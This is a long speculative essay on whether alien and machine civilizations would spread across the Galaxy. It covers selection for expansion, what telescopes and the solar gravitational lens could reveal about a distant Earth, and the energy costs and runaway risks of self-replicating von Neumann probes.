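Even if the typical civilization wants to stay at home, a single expanding one could come to hold almost all the occupied star systems. If there are 1,000 civilizations, 999 might stay in their home systems while the other spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, without pausing. If there are a thousand suitable stars within 100 light-years, as Bracewell estimated, the expanding civilization holds about 1,000 systems after 1,000 years, roughly as many as all the others together. After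 10,000 years it holds about a million, or 99.9% of all the occupied systems.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, agrees with Hart that it is enough for a few civilizations to expand, even if most do not, since a single old civilization could seed a large region within millions of years. Visitors to any planet are therefore likely to come from an unusual minority.

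For selection to shape what the settlers want, some settlements must be keener to spread than others, and their daughter settlements must tend to inherit that keenness. The inheritance can be quite unreliable. Suppose each keen settlement founds two others, and each of those has a 90% chance of being keen too. The number of keen settlements then grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation. If the chance is only 40%, the factor is 0.8 and the expansion eventually dies out. With two daughters per keen settlement, any chance above 50% keeps their number growing, at least while there is room.

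Selection for conquest also requires competition over the same systems. A lineage can spread without displacing anyone while there are plenty of empty ones. Suppose one system in a thousand is inhabited, and one lineage takes every system it reaches while another skips the inhabited ones. The first gains only 0.1% more territory, and it has to fight for the extra. Selection would strongly favour fast settlers but barely favour conquerors until the empty systems ran out. Conquest might bring a larger advantage if the inhabited worlds would otherwise become dangerous rivals. This gives us more reason to expect visitors who are good at spreading than visitors who attack.

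The argument from selection fails if there is only one lineage and its goals never change, because selection requires variation. An engineered intelligence might keep its goals fixed by checking its copies for errors. Hippke speculates that digital minds in close communication could merge into a single entity, with shared aims and no destructive competition. That might work within one planetary system, but between minds 100 light-years apart, a message and its reply would take at least 200 years, and their aims could change before they agreed.

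Enforcement could also stop the process. Suppose a settlement 100 light-years from home breaks the rules and starts spreading outward at a tenth of light speed. The home civilization learns of it after 100 years and at once sends an order to stop. The order reaches the frontier about 222 years after the rebellion began, when the rebels have advanced another 22 light-years, and they may ignore it. Effective enforcement would therefore have to be local. A civilization that wanted to restrain its neighbours as well would have to spread first, placing machines in their systems.

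### Would machines escape the pressure?

Some astronomers think that most old intelligences are postbiological, meaning that they are artificial or have redesigned themselves beyond their evolved form. Steven Dick derives this from his Intelligence Principle. *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future* (Miletić 2015) quotes his argument that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so, "or fail to do so at its peril". The astronomer Seth Shostak argues that humans developed AI so soon after radio that any aliens we encounter have probably developed it too.

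The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio also base their argument on timing, in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. Human technological civilization has lasted a few thousand years at most, and machines may overtake us within another century or two and could then last for billions of years. If intelligent life on other planets has a similar history, we would be very unlikely to find it during its short biological stage.

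In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) tried to estimate how likely artificial and biological intelligence each are to dominate the Milky Way. He used the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and by how long civilizations last. Since nobody knows most of these values, he drew them at random from wide ranges, 100,000 times per run. In his main scenario, artificial intelligence dominates in 48.2% of cases and biological intelligence in 15.7%, and the rest have no detectable intelligence.

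These odds depend heavily on how he defines "dominates". De Visscher counts a galaxy as artificial if it has more than one detectable artificial intelligence, however many biological civilizations it has, because he assumes that machines spread faster. In a second scenario, biological civilizations last longer and typically outnumber the artificial ones by about 100 to 1, but artificial intelligence still dominates in 48.0% of cases, against 29.1% for biological intelligence. His results support the view that alien machines may well exist, but they are not evidence of whether machines want to expand, because he assumed that they would spread faster.

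Rees and Livio argue that natural selection rewards the fittest, but that the later development of machines won't involve natural selection and so needn't be aggressive or expansionist. They suggest that electronic civilizations might lead contemplative lives for a billion years. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* similarly predicts that territoriality and the drive to expand will lose their relevance once evolution becomes postbiological.

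This seems right about inherited urges, since a machine's makers needn't give it a desire for territory. But natural selection can also act on machines if they copy themselves imperfectly and some of the differences affect how fast they spread. A machine can avoid this by making no copies or only faithful ones, but being artificial isn't enough. Dick's argument has a related problem. If the peril that pushes societies towards greater intelligence comes from rivals, he has to explain why the rivalry would end once they were all machines, and one possible reason is that one of them had defeated the others.

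Machines can also inherit evolved motives for space travel from their makers. Miletić expects the first alien AI to carry its designers' goals and some marks of their culture. He also thinks the survival instinct will push every sentient species to settle beyond its own planet, and that machines will go first because space is deadly to living bodies.

Which motives the machine keeps after that depends on whether each was an end or a means. Omohundro's chess robot example suggests that an agent will protect its final goals but has good reason to replace methods that no longer work. A machine built to love discovery would probably go on loving it, but if its curiosity were only a rule for finding useful things, it could drop the rule once it had a better one. Disgust at parasites would be of little use in a body that can't catch a disease, although the machine might need something similar to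 protect itself from hostile software.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) proposes two other reasons why advanced AIs might not fill the Galaxy. Diminishing returns would restrain only easily satisfied agents, and agents that always want more would end up with the territory. Cooperation could reduce fighting among civilizations that deal with one another repeatedly, but it gives them less reason to spare a young species that has nothing to offer and can't retaliate, unless they care about it for its own sake.

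### Prestige, backups and the quiet expansion filter

In a Russian article from May 2026, Sergey Popov proposed that AI might remove the motive for expansion while leaving its makers in charge, at least in name. According to Ivliev, Popov argues that civilizations eventually become too complex for their members to manage, so they delegate their largest decisions to AI. If the main reasons for expanding across the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will decide against it.

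Popov's argument has a gap if "rational" means only good at pursuing one's goals. A civilization that wants glory for its own sake can rationally spend resources on it, and an AI that served that civilization well would organize a grand expedition. The argument works better if the civilization wanted prestige only as a means, for instance to attract allies. The AI might then skip the expedition and choose an equally convincing display that takes fewer resources.

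Even so, people have wanted to expand into space for other reasons. Ivliev cites the Russian space theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who considered spreading life through the cosmos a moral duty. Ivliev also accepts Popov's criticism of prestige, but says it doesn't apply to reasons such as survival and knowledge. An AI that doesn't care about prestige may still want a backup in case its home system is destroyed, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict.

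Ivliev's argument begins at a threshold he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. A civilization reaches it when its industry and computing can keep running and growing away from the home planet with little help from biological beings. This requires AI that can plan over long periods, robots that can build and repair, local raw materials, factories for critical parts, computers that last for centuries, and a way to launch probes to nearby stars. He guesses humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold.

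Past the threshold, Ivliev argues, probes take so few resources that at least one civilization will send them. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed carries about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. He counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. One launch a year would send a probe to each within 10,000 years, and the farthest would need another 10,000 years to arrive. If each successful probe built two or three more from local material, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

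He states the case for backups as

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would end the civilization if it had no backup elsewhere, *V* is the value it places on its survival and heritage, and *c* is the cost of the programme. Since *c* is tiny, he concludes that a civilization would refuse only if it faced no danger or didn't care about its long-term future.

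But the formula assumes that backups always work and never cause harm. A more complete version is

*pqV* > *c* + *rV*

where *q* is the chance that the backup saves what the civilization wanted to save, and *r* is the chance that the programme itself brings disaster, for example because a copy turns hostile or a stranger traces a probe back to its origin. Suppose *p* is 1%, *q* is 50% and *r* is also 1%. The expected benefit is 0.005*V* and the expected harm is 0.01*V*, so the civilization should refuse even if the probes are free. If *r* is only 0.1%, it should go ahead as long as the cost is below 0.004*V*. The price of a launch therefore matters less than whether the civilization can control what it launches. Ivliev takes the danger of uncontrolled copying seriously and expects limits on replication, with local audits and built-in conditions for shutting probes down. His formula leaves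 out the risk that these measures fail.

He expects the expansion to be quiet as well as controlled, with small probes that spend long periods dormant and avoid disturbing living worlds. The "grabby aliens" model, by contrast, concerns civilizations that expand visibly. He infers from the lack of any accepted trace of such probes that probably no old, stable civilization past the threshold has ever existed close enough to reach us. The "filter" in his title is whatever usually stops civilizations before they get that far.

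The two halves of his proposal are in tension, because the quieter the probes are, the less we learn from not having found any. Ivliev admits that undetected probes are possible, but he considers their absence the simpler explanation, since otherwise every old civilization would have to stay hidden and avoid using resources on a large scale.

Ivliev lists six rational goals for expansion: spreading the risk of disaster, storing knowledge, preserving the civilization's biology, duplicating its computers, keeping future options open, and making scientific observations. Only the last gives the watcher 100 light-years away a reason to choose a planet because it is inhabited.

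### Whose hopes and fears?

Ideas of both the contemplative machine and the expanding one may reflect the people who imagine them more than any real alien intelligence. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, argues that scientists looking for aliens have repeatedly projected worries about their own civilization onto others. At a US–Soviet conference in 1971, the astronomer James Elliot suggested exploding the two countries' combined nuclear arsenals far from Earth so that aliens might detect the X-rays. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed using nuclear explosions as signal lamps. Today, when many people worry about climate change, researchers discuss searching the atmospheres of distant planets for industrial pollution. Charbonneau sees the same pattern in the prediction that we will mostly find AI.

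Ivliev's paper is open to the same suspicion. He supports the idea of an alien industrial threshold partly with company plans from 2026, including SpaceX's proposal for up to a million satellites carrying AI computers. He presents these plans as evidence that people are already working on the building blocks. But they show only what one species is trying to do at one moment, and its plans a century from now may look nothing like them.

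But an idea that comes from anxiety can still be right. Although Charbonneau concludes that we know nothing about alien intelligence, some of the arguments here don't depend on such knowledge. The energy of a 10-kilogram probe is the same whoever launches it, and a lineage that spreads will hold more systems than one that doesn't, whatever their motives. Projection is a much more serious problem for claims about what aliens would enjoy or find boring. Rees and Livio themselves say that we won't be able to understand the machines' motives. If so, we have no more reason to expect contemplation than conquest.

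## What can be learned without leaving home

The more an intelligence can learn from home, the less a visit would add to its knowledge (*K* in the rule for when a visit is worthwhile), and the less reason it has to go. Human astronomers are designing telescopes to look for life on planets like ours, so they have worked out in some detail what better telescopes could show.

### Finding a living planet

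Suppose the planet 100 light-years from the watcher is a twin of Earth and orbits a twin of the Sun. If it passes in front of its star, which is called a transit, it dims the star slightly, and a little starlight filters through its air on the way to the watcher. Each gas absorbs particular colours, so the watcher can work out which gases are there. But only about one watcher in 215 would be in the right place to see Earth transit the Sun, and Earth would block less than 0.01% of the sunlight. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, explain that astronomers can currently use transits to study the air of potentially habitable planets only around small red stars, and that they will need direct imaging for a planet like Earth.

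Direct imaging means blocking out the star and photographing the planet itself, as a single dot. The Sun outshines Earth by more than a billion times, so the blocking has to be extremely good. NASA hopes to manage it in the 2040s with the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope with a mirror 6 to 8 metres across, which should photograph at least 25 potentially habitable planets. A dot is enough to identify gases. Oxygen is a promising one, especially alongside methane, because the two destroy each other and something has to keep replacing them. (Lifeless processes can sometimes imitate signs of life, so a careful watcher would want more than one.)

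Earth's air has contained oxygen for roughly two billion years, though for much of that time it held less than today. Anyone within range with a good enough telescope could have identified Earth as a living planet from that oxygen long before it had animals. This matters when estimating how rare visitors must be.

Zuckerman finds it inconceivable that a million-year-old civilization wouldn't have done such a survey. He counts about 200,000 old Sun-like stars within 650 light-years and estimates that 60,000 of them have a potentially habitable planet. He then guesses that one in ten of those planets has life, and that one in ten of the planets with life has both land and sea. Within 100 light-years, those figures give about 700 stars and 22 planets with life, two of them with both land and sea. Zuckerman admits that his guess about life could be too high by orders of magnitude. If it is roughly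 right, the watcher has few enough planets with life to study each one closely.

### Finding technology

Technology is much easier to miss, because it has existed on Earth for only a short time. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) dates the first radio message to 1895. A watcher who looked at Earth at a random moment in the last two billion years would have had about one chance in 15 million of finding anyone using radio.

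Sheikh and colleagues also calculated how far away we could detect a copy of present-day Earth with existing or planned instruments. The last column of the table extends their results to the watcher's distance, assuming that the collecting area needed grows with the square of the distance, as it does when all else is equal.

| Trace of present-day Earth | Farthest detection with our instruments | Collecting area needed at 100 light-years, compared with ours |
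|---|---|---|
| Radar for studying planets and asteroids | 12,000 light-years | No increase |
| Radio commands to distant spacecraft | 65 light-years | 2.4 times |
| Nitrogen dioxide, largely from burning fuel | 5.7 light-years | 300 times |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 light-years | 625 times |
| City lights | 0.036 light-years | 8 million times |

To pick up our phone networks, the watcher would need about 120,000 radio dishes like the 197 that Sheikh and colleagues assumed. To see our city lights, it would need a mirror 17 kilometres across. Both are enormous by our standards, but probably not by those of a civilization that can cross interstellar space.

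Some of these figures are optimistic. The nitrogen dioxide figure assumes a cloudless planet and 1980 pollution levels, which were two to three times today's. Planetary radar works only in short bursts, and the watcher would have to be in line with the beam. The strongest signals also haven't travelled far yet. In 2026, a watcher 100 light-years away receives light and radio that left Earth in 1926, before anyone had built a planetary radar or launched a spacecraft.

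An older civilization's technology isn't necessarily easier to detect. Haqq-Misra and colleagues examined what telescopes could detect in ten detailed scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now. The Habitable Worlds Observatory could find carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which together suggest technology, in up to eight. A later mid-infrared telescope could find industrial refrigerants in four, and radio telescopes could pick up directed transmissions in two. But in two scenarios the air is the same as it was before agriculture, so astronomers would find no trace of technology in it. Such a civilization may be "indistinguishable from nature," a phrase the paper borrows from the novelist Karl Schroeder.

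Even a large, rich population might not stand out. According to Centauri Dreams, *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu et al., 2024) considers 30 billion people with a high standard of living. Such a population would use much less energy than its planet receives from sunlight. Even if solar panels covered 23% of the land, a telescope like the Habitable Worlds Observatory would need several hundred hours to detect them from about 30 light-years away.

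A long-term observer can look for changes that a brief survey would miss. We are releasing carbon dioxide about ten times as fast as one of the most rapid natural releases in Earth's recent geological history. Sheikh and colleagues point out that such a change can be a sign of technology even when no single measurement would be.

### Seeing the surface

To see continents or cities, the watcher has to spread the dot out into a picture. Light waves spread as they pass through any opening, which blurs the image, and a wider telescope blurs it less. The width needed is

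*D* = 1.22 *λL*/*x*

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *L* is the distance to the planet and *x* is the size of the smallest detail the watcher wants to see. For green light of 500 nanometres, a distance of 100 light-years and detail 1 km across, *D* is about 580,000 km, or one and a half times the distance from Earth to the Moon. For detail 100 km across it is 5,800 km, which is less than half the width of the Earth. To see detail 1 metre across, the telescope would have to be nearly four times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

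Several smaller telescopes can take the place of one huge mirror by combining their light. The sharpness of the picture depends on how far apart they are. Zuckerman suggests that an array 2,000 km across could distinguish continents from oceans at 650 light-years. At 100 light-years, the same array could show details about 460 km across.

But spreading the telescopes out doesn't collect more light. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, calculates that a telescope with a collecting area of 100 square metres would receive about four photons a second, in one band of green light, from an Earth 33 light-years away. From 100 light-years it would receive about 0.4. The planet's visible disc covers 128 million square kilometres, so at 100 light-years the telescope would receive about one photon from each square kilometre every ten years.

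To collect 100 photons from every square kilometre in a one-minute exposure, short enough that the clouds don't move much, the watcher would need telescopes with a total area of about 51,000 square kilometres. Two small telescopes 580,000 km apart could resolve kilometre-scale detail but would collect almost no light. For detail 100 km across, each patch is 10,000 times larger in area, so about 5 square kilometres of mirror would be enough. Leftover starlight and glowing dust would increase both areas.

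Turyshev finds that every conventional method falls short by a factor of 100 to 100,000, even for a ten-by-ten-pixel map at 33 light-years. But he is judging what humans might build. A civilization with far more industry could get past both limits by building more and larger telescopes.

### Using a star as a lens

The watcher could also use its own star as a lens, because gravity bends light. Light that grazes the edge of the Sun turns by about 1/2,000 of a degree, so rays that graze opposite edges meet about 548 astronomical units (AU) behind the Sun. One AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun, and Neptune is at about 30 AU. Rays that pass farther from the Sun bend less and meet farther out, so the focus is a line that starts at about 548 AU and continues outwards. The line would start at a different distance for a star with a different mass or size.

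A telescope on that line, looking back at the Sun, would show the planet's light as a thin ring around the Sun. *Direct Multipixel Imaging and Spectroscopy of an Exoplanet* (2018) proposes observing between about 660 and 850 AU, using light that has passed a little farther from the Sun's edge. A craft that gets there in 20 years would be going too fast to stop, so it would have to observe as it flew on.

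The lens projects a blurred image of the planet. For an Earth-sized planet 98 light-years away, the image at 650 AU is about 1.3 km wide. The craft has to travel through the image and measure the brightness of the ring at thousands of points. A computer then removes the blur and reconstructs a map.

*Resolved imaging of exoplanets with the solar gravitational lens* (Turyshev and Toth, 2022) claims that a telescope using the Sun's gravity as a lens could produce a high-quality picture of an Earth-like planet at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, in about 14 months of observing. The picture would be 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with each pixel covering 13 km. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (Turyshev, 2026) simulates a 1-metre telescope using the same lens to observe an Earth-like planet 98 light-years away. In the simulation,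 341 days of observing recovered details 200 to 230 km across. Without the lens, a telescope would have to be almost 3,000 km wide to match that.

Most of the noise comes from the Sun's corona, its glowing outer atmosphere, which in Turyshev's simulation sends the telescope about 77,000 times as much light as the planet does. The craft can measure the corona's light and subtract it, but the random variation in that light remains. An error of ten parts per million in this measurement would produce a false signal about three-quarters as strong as the planet's. The craft must also know its position in the image to about 30 centimetres. *A mission architecture to reach and operate at the focal region* (2022) notes that the image is always moving, because the Sun, the other star and the planet are all moving.

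Turyshev assumes that the telescope can separate the ring from the Sun. A 1-metre mirror would blur light over a radius about twice the gap between them, so the craft would probably need a larger mirror or a separate screen to block the Sun. The Sun is also slightly flattened, and Toth (2025) warns in *Peeking under the clouds* that this can shift light by several hundred metres in an image only 1.3 km wide.

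Toth helped to develop the idea and now doubts that it is practical. He simulated 500 hours of observations of a cloudless Earth and could barely recognize the continents. When clouds covered 14% of the planet, the noise was stronger than the signal. With close to 70% cloud cover, as on the real Earth, he couldn't recover a meaningful map. Turyshev did get maps through simulated clouds by combining 16 passes, which would take one craft about 15 years, but one of his main tests assumed only 25% cloud cover. Neither has shown that the lens could map a planet as cloudy as ours. A watcher with centuries to spare could average over many more cloudy days, or use 10,000 telescopes to sample the whole image at once, as Toth suggests.

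The lens also can't be pointed at another planet. The image lies on the line from the planet through the centre of the Sun, so a craft can observe only what is directly behind the Sun. To switch to a target one degree away in the sky, a craft at 650 AU would have to move about 11 AU sideways, which is farther than Saturn is from the Sun. Sending another craft is easier. On Zuckerman's guesses, our watcher would need about 22 craft, or 22 fleets, to cover the living worlds within 100 light-years. All of them would stay near the watcher's own star, so this is still remote monitoring.

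### What no telescope can show

Even a very wide telescope array can't separate details much smaller than the wavelength of the light it collects. The letters of a DNA molecule are about 0.3 nanometres apart, less than a thousandth of the wavelength of green light. A distant watcher might therefore recognize a pigment like chlorophyll by its colour, but it couldn't read the plant's genome.

Much of what is on a planet also sends no light into space. Sheikh and colleagues mention microplastics in soil and seawater, and the radioactive layer that nuclear tests left in the ground. Both are found all over the Earth, but a watcher would probably have to come here to notice them, or to find fossils or read messages sent by cable. The watcher could record radio messages that escape into space, but the senders may have encrypted them. A much better computer might break some codes, but no computer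 can break one whose key is random, has the same length as the message and is never reused.

The inhabitants' intentions are even harder to learn. Sheikh and colleagues imagine a distant observer who mistakes our planetary radar for conversations with spacecraft, or who can't tell whether our pollution comes from reckless industry or a deliberate attempt to change the climate. Watching for longer would help, because an observer who saw the ozone layer thin and then recover could infer that somebody had noticed the damage. But the inhabitants themselves may not have decided how they would treat a visitor.

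Better telescopes also can't make light arrive sooner. An observer 100 light-years away today would see Earth as it was in 1926, before nuclear weapons, satellites or electronic computers, and would miss nearly everything that might make us dangerous.

### Which goals this satisfies

An intelligence that only wants to know how common life is, or to catalogue living worlds without detailing their biochemistry, can stay at home. One looking for raw materials can also choose its targets from home, since it can estimate the size and composition of planets from their light.

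Telescopes give a watcher only part of the early warning it needs about rivals. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the planet already had technology when the light left, and that its telescopes would detect technology in eight cases out of ten. These figures are only an illustration, because Haqq-Misra and colleagues didn't say how likely each of their scenarios is. If the telescopes find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. In the earlier example, a rival would do 100 units of harm and a defence would use up 5. If any technology on the planet would become such a rival, a perfect report from a probe is now worth about 2.1 units, compared with 4.5 before the watcher used its telescopes. A lens telescope could lower the value of the probe's report further, because Haqq-Misra and colleagues think it could reveal large surface features in the two scenarios where the air shows nothing.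 No telescope could detect technology that appeared on the planet during the last 100 years.

Even perfect telescopes barely reduce *K* for an intelligence that wants to compare genomes or copy inventions that the inhabitants keep to themselves. It has to send something close to the planet or find another way to learn what is there.

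## What a probe costs and what it adds

One kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, or 125 gigawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt power station would take about five days to produce. A watcher 100 light-years away that wants a genome, or a close look at another world's machines, needs at least this much energy for every kilogram it sends at that speed, and the probe takes 1,000 years to arrive.

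This figure doesn't account for losses in the launcher or for stopping the probe. A probe that didn't stop would cross a region as wide as the Earth's orbit in less than three hours. It could take good pictures, but it couldn't collect anything or see what happened next.

### Stopping at the other end

The obvious way to stop is to fire a rocket forwards. The probe then has to carry its braking fuel all the way, and the launcher has to accelerate that fuel too. For speeds well below that of light, the mass at launch for each kilogram that arrives is about

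*M* = exp(*v*/*w*)

where *v* is the speed the probe has to lose, *w* is the speed of the rocket's exhaust, and exp means 2.718 raised to that power. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put *w* at about 8% of light speed for a rocket powered by nuclear fusion. With that engine, stopping one kilogram from a tenth of light speed means launching 3.3 kilograms. From half of light speed it means launching about 670 kilograms, and from 80% about 450,000 (these two figures include a correction for relativity). A patient watcher can avoid nearly all of this by going slowly.

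A one-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would weigh 3.3 tonnes at launch. If the launcher wastes half its energy, a one-gigawatt power station would need 94 years to supply enough for the launch. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, according to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, so the launch would take as much energy as we use in about 41 hours. A civilization that turned a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts into usable power would have enough energy after 23 billionths of a second.

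Freitas (1980), in *Interstellar Probes*, thought that only civilizations with at least a star's entire power output could realistically use either probes or radio beacons, and that the two would take similar amounts of energy. If so, such a civilization can't save much energy by sending messages instead of probes.

A light sail needs no fuel on board. Light pushes on anything that reflects it, so a laser or a star can drive a probe attached to a large, very thin mirror. The push is weak because most of the energy leaves with the reflected light. To bring a probe to a tenth of light speed, the beam has to deliver about ten times the probe's final kinetic energy. On arrival, the probe can turn its sail towards the new star and use the starlight to slow down. Hippke reports that a realistic sail, weighing around a gram per square metre, could reach 1% of light speed and stop using only starlight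 and magnetic fields, though not at dim red stars. At that speed, the watcher's probe would take 10,000 years instead of 1,000, and each kilogram would carry a hundredth of the kinetic energy.

### Probes that build probes

A self-replicating probe builds copies of itself from material at its destination. It is often called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in theory how a machine could build any device from instructions, including a copy of itself. The probe stops at an asteroid or a moon, sets up a power supply, and refines metals from the rock to build a factory that makes new probes. Each new probe gets a copy of the instructions and leaves for another star. The stars along the way supply the energy for these later launches.

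*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Freitas with the first quantitative engineering study of a self-replicating probe, in 1979–1980, before Tipler made the idea famous. The part of his design that did the copying weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to make a copy, mainly because it collected fuel so slowly.

The space engineer Alex Ellery has recently studied how a probe could do this. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he calls replication the most economical way to explore space. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, he examines what materials a probe would find to build with. He considers our Moon an ideal manufacturing base and thinks a probe could use local materials there to build a nuclear reactor similar to Magnox, an early British design that used unenriched uranium. Other planetary systems probably have similar rock, since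 the debris that has fallen onto several nearby white dwarf stars is mostly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, as in our own asteroids. But nobody has yet built a machine that can make all of its own parts from raw rock.

If probes can build more probes, the number of destinations hardly affects the sender's cost. Suppose the sender launches ten probes, each of them builds ten more, and each of those builds another ten, for a total of 1,110. After eight more rounds there would be over 100 billion, about one for every two stars in the Galaxy, and the sender would still have launched only ten. In the rule *K* + *P* > *C* + *R*, *C* is then the cost of the first generation.

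Replicating probes are a poor choice for a short list of targets, though. By Zuckerman's guesses, about 22 living planets lie within 100 light-years of our watcher. Twenty-two simple one-tonne probes together weigh much less than a single 500-tonne replicator, and they can't multiply out of control. A watcher has reason to build replicators if it wants to reach thousands of worlds or can make the replicators very small.

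### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg tried to estimate how far a civilization could spread using small probes. They worked from two assumptions rather than a finished design. The first was that humans will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and the second was that machines will be able to do any task people can. Because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak that produces more acorns, they settled on a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and arms. They kept Freitas's 500 tonnes as an upper limit.

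The power comes from solar collectors built by dismantling the planet Mercury. Mining starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. The mined material becomes mirrors and collectors that orbit the Sun and send back power for more mining, so the work starts slowly and then becomes very fast. Dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years, and most of the mass is removed in the last four.

Fixed launchers, such as long rows of magnetic coils, then fire probes straight at other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg aim two probes at each galaxy. At the highest speed they aim 40, because hitting a dust grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram would destroy a probe. The table shows what the launches require if the collectors turn a third of the Sun's light into power and the launchers waste half of that power.

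| Braking engine | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass of one probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times depend heavily on the guess that a replicator weighs 30 grams. With a 500-tonne replicator, the six hours become 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If space held ten times as many large grains, they say, it would be hard to get beyond the small group of galaxies around ours.

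But a planet 100 light-years away is a much easier target than another galaxy. A civilization with even a tiny fraction of this power could easily spare the energy to send a probe there, so a lack of energy can't be what stops it.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also needs only two or three rounds of copying, because a probe that reaches a new galaxy builds its own collectors and launches copies at nearly all of that galaxy's stars at once. With so few generations, selection would do little to favor faster or greedier settlers.

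### Would a careful civilization build one?

Tipler argued that any advanced civilization would choose self-replicating probes because they are economical. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that a civilization clever enough to build such probes would have the sense not to. As Centauri Dreams summarizes their argument, the machines are too much like a virus and would endanger both their makers and every species they met. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports their estimate that if the probes kept multiplying exponentially, the descendants of a single one could use up the whole mass of the Galaxy within 2 million years.

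This figure assumes that every copy goes on copying until nothing is left. No sensible designer would want that, but a mutation might make some copy do it anyway. Tipler admitted this in his original paper. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) reports his answer that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight, so they can build in restrictions that stop a faulty copy from reproducing.

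Wiley suggests that a simple checksum, a short number calculated from the probe's instructions, might be enough. A new probe would repeat the calculation before starting work and never switch on if the answer was wrong. He also compares copying probes to cell division. Exploring the whole Galaxy would require around 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that the risk of a runaway probe is about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even without engineered safeguards.

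That number is hard to believe, because it assumes that a factory copies a starship as reliably as a body copies a cell. Unlike a tumour, which dies with the patient, a runaway probe can also go on to the next star. But Wiley is right that the number of copies matters. If one copying in a trillion produces a dangerous machine, a project with a million copies has about one chance in a million of producing at least one. A project with 100 billion copies has a chance of almost 10%. Replication keeps the sender's cost fixed as the project grows, but *R* keeps rising.

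Ellery proposes limiting the number of generations as well as checking for errors. He borrows the idea from the Hayflick limit, the number of times an ordinary human cell can divide before it stops. If each probe builds ten copies and the line ends after four generations, one founder can have at most 11,110 descendants. A mutation could break the generation counter, so the limit works only with good error correction.

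Copying errors might also stop the probes from spreading. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that errors can build up uncontrollably in any self-replicating system with imperfect parts, because inaccurate machines build even less accurate ones. Since resources and lifespans are finite, he thinks the best probe design will always end this way, leaving each civilization with only a small sphere of probes. Ellery replies that error correction can protect the instructions, while precise measurement and calibration can protect the hardware. A probe that checks its tools against something fixed, such as the wavelength of a particular colour of light, doesn't inherit its parent's inaccuracies. This seems a good answer for a network that needs four or five generations, but a less certain one for a network that needs hundreds.

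The planetary scientists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that some mutant probes would start to prey on the others. Wiley doubts that these predators could catch normal probes, because the normal probes are always moving outwards at full speed and the predators also have to stop to reproduce. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites work by Duncan Forgan that found predators had little effect on the number of probes. So predators are unlikely to remove the probes that a careless civilization releases.

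None of these safeguards helps if the original design is wrong. Error correction makes each copy match the first probe, so it also preserves a badly chosen goal or a hidden flaw. Wiley expects that advanced probes would be at least as intelligent as humans and would recognize a dangerous offspring. But if all the probes shared the same mistaken goal, they would not see that goal as abnormal.

Sagan and Newman therefore have a point that a careful civilization should fear such probes, but their argument rules the probes out only if everyone is careful, including every group within a civilization that is able to launch one. Kipping calculates that if only one star in 10¹⁶ had ever produced probes spreading at a tenth of light speed, they would by now have filled more than 99.9% of the universe. Armstrong and Sandberg add that caution could be a reason to launch, because a civilization worried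 about other people's replicators might send out its own first to keep watch and stop anyone else from building them.

### A network across the Galaxy

Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, describes how a civilization near the centre of the Galaxy might watch all of it. The civilization launches 50 probes, and each builds and launches ten more. After three such replications, he says, every probe could sit in the middle of its own sphere of space, 100 light-years in radius, and the spheres would fill the disc of the Galaxy. The probes advance at 1% of light speed on average, including building time. The disc is about 100,000 light-years across, so they reach its edge in about 5 million years.

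The travel time is right, but there aren't enough probes. Three tenfold replications turn 50 probes into 50,000, while a single flat layer of such spheres, packed as tightly as possible without overlapping, needs over 200,000. A fourth replication would provide 500,000, enough for one layer. But Hippke gives the disc's thickness as 600 parsecs, or about 2,000 light-years, which is room for about ten layers, so Lane needs a fifth replication. His plan still works, because making more copies per star system doesn't lengthen the journey to the edge, and the sender still launches only 50.

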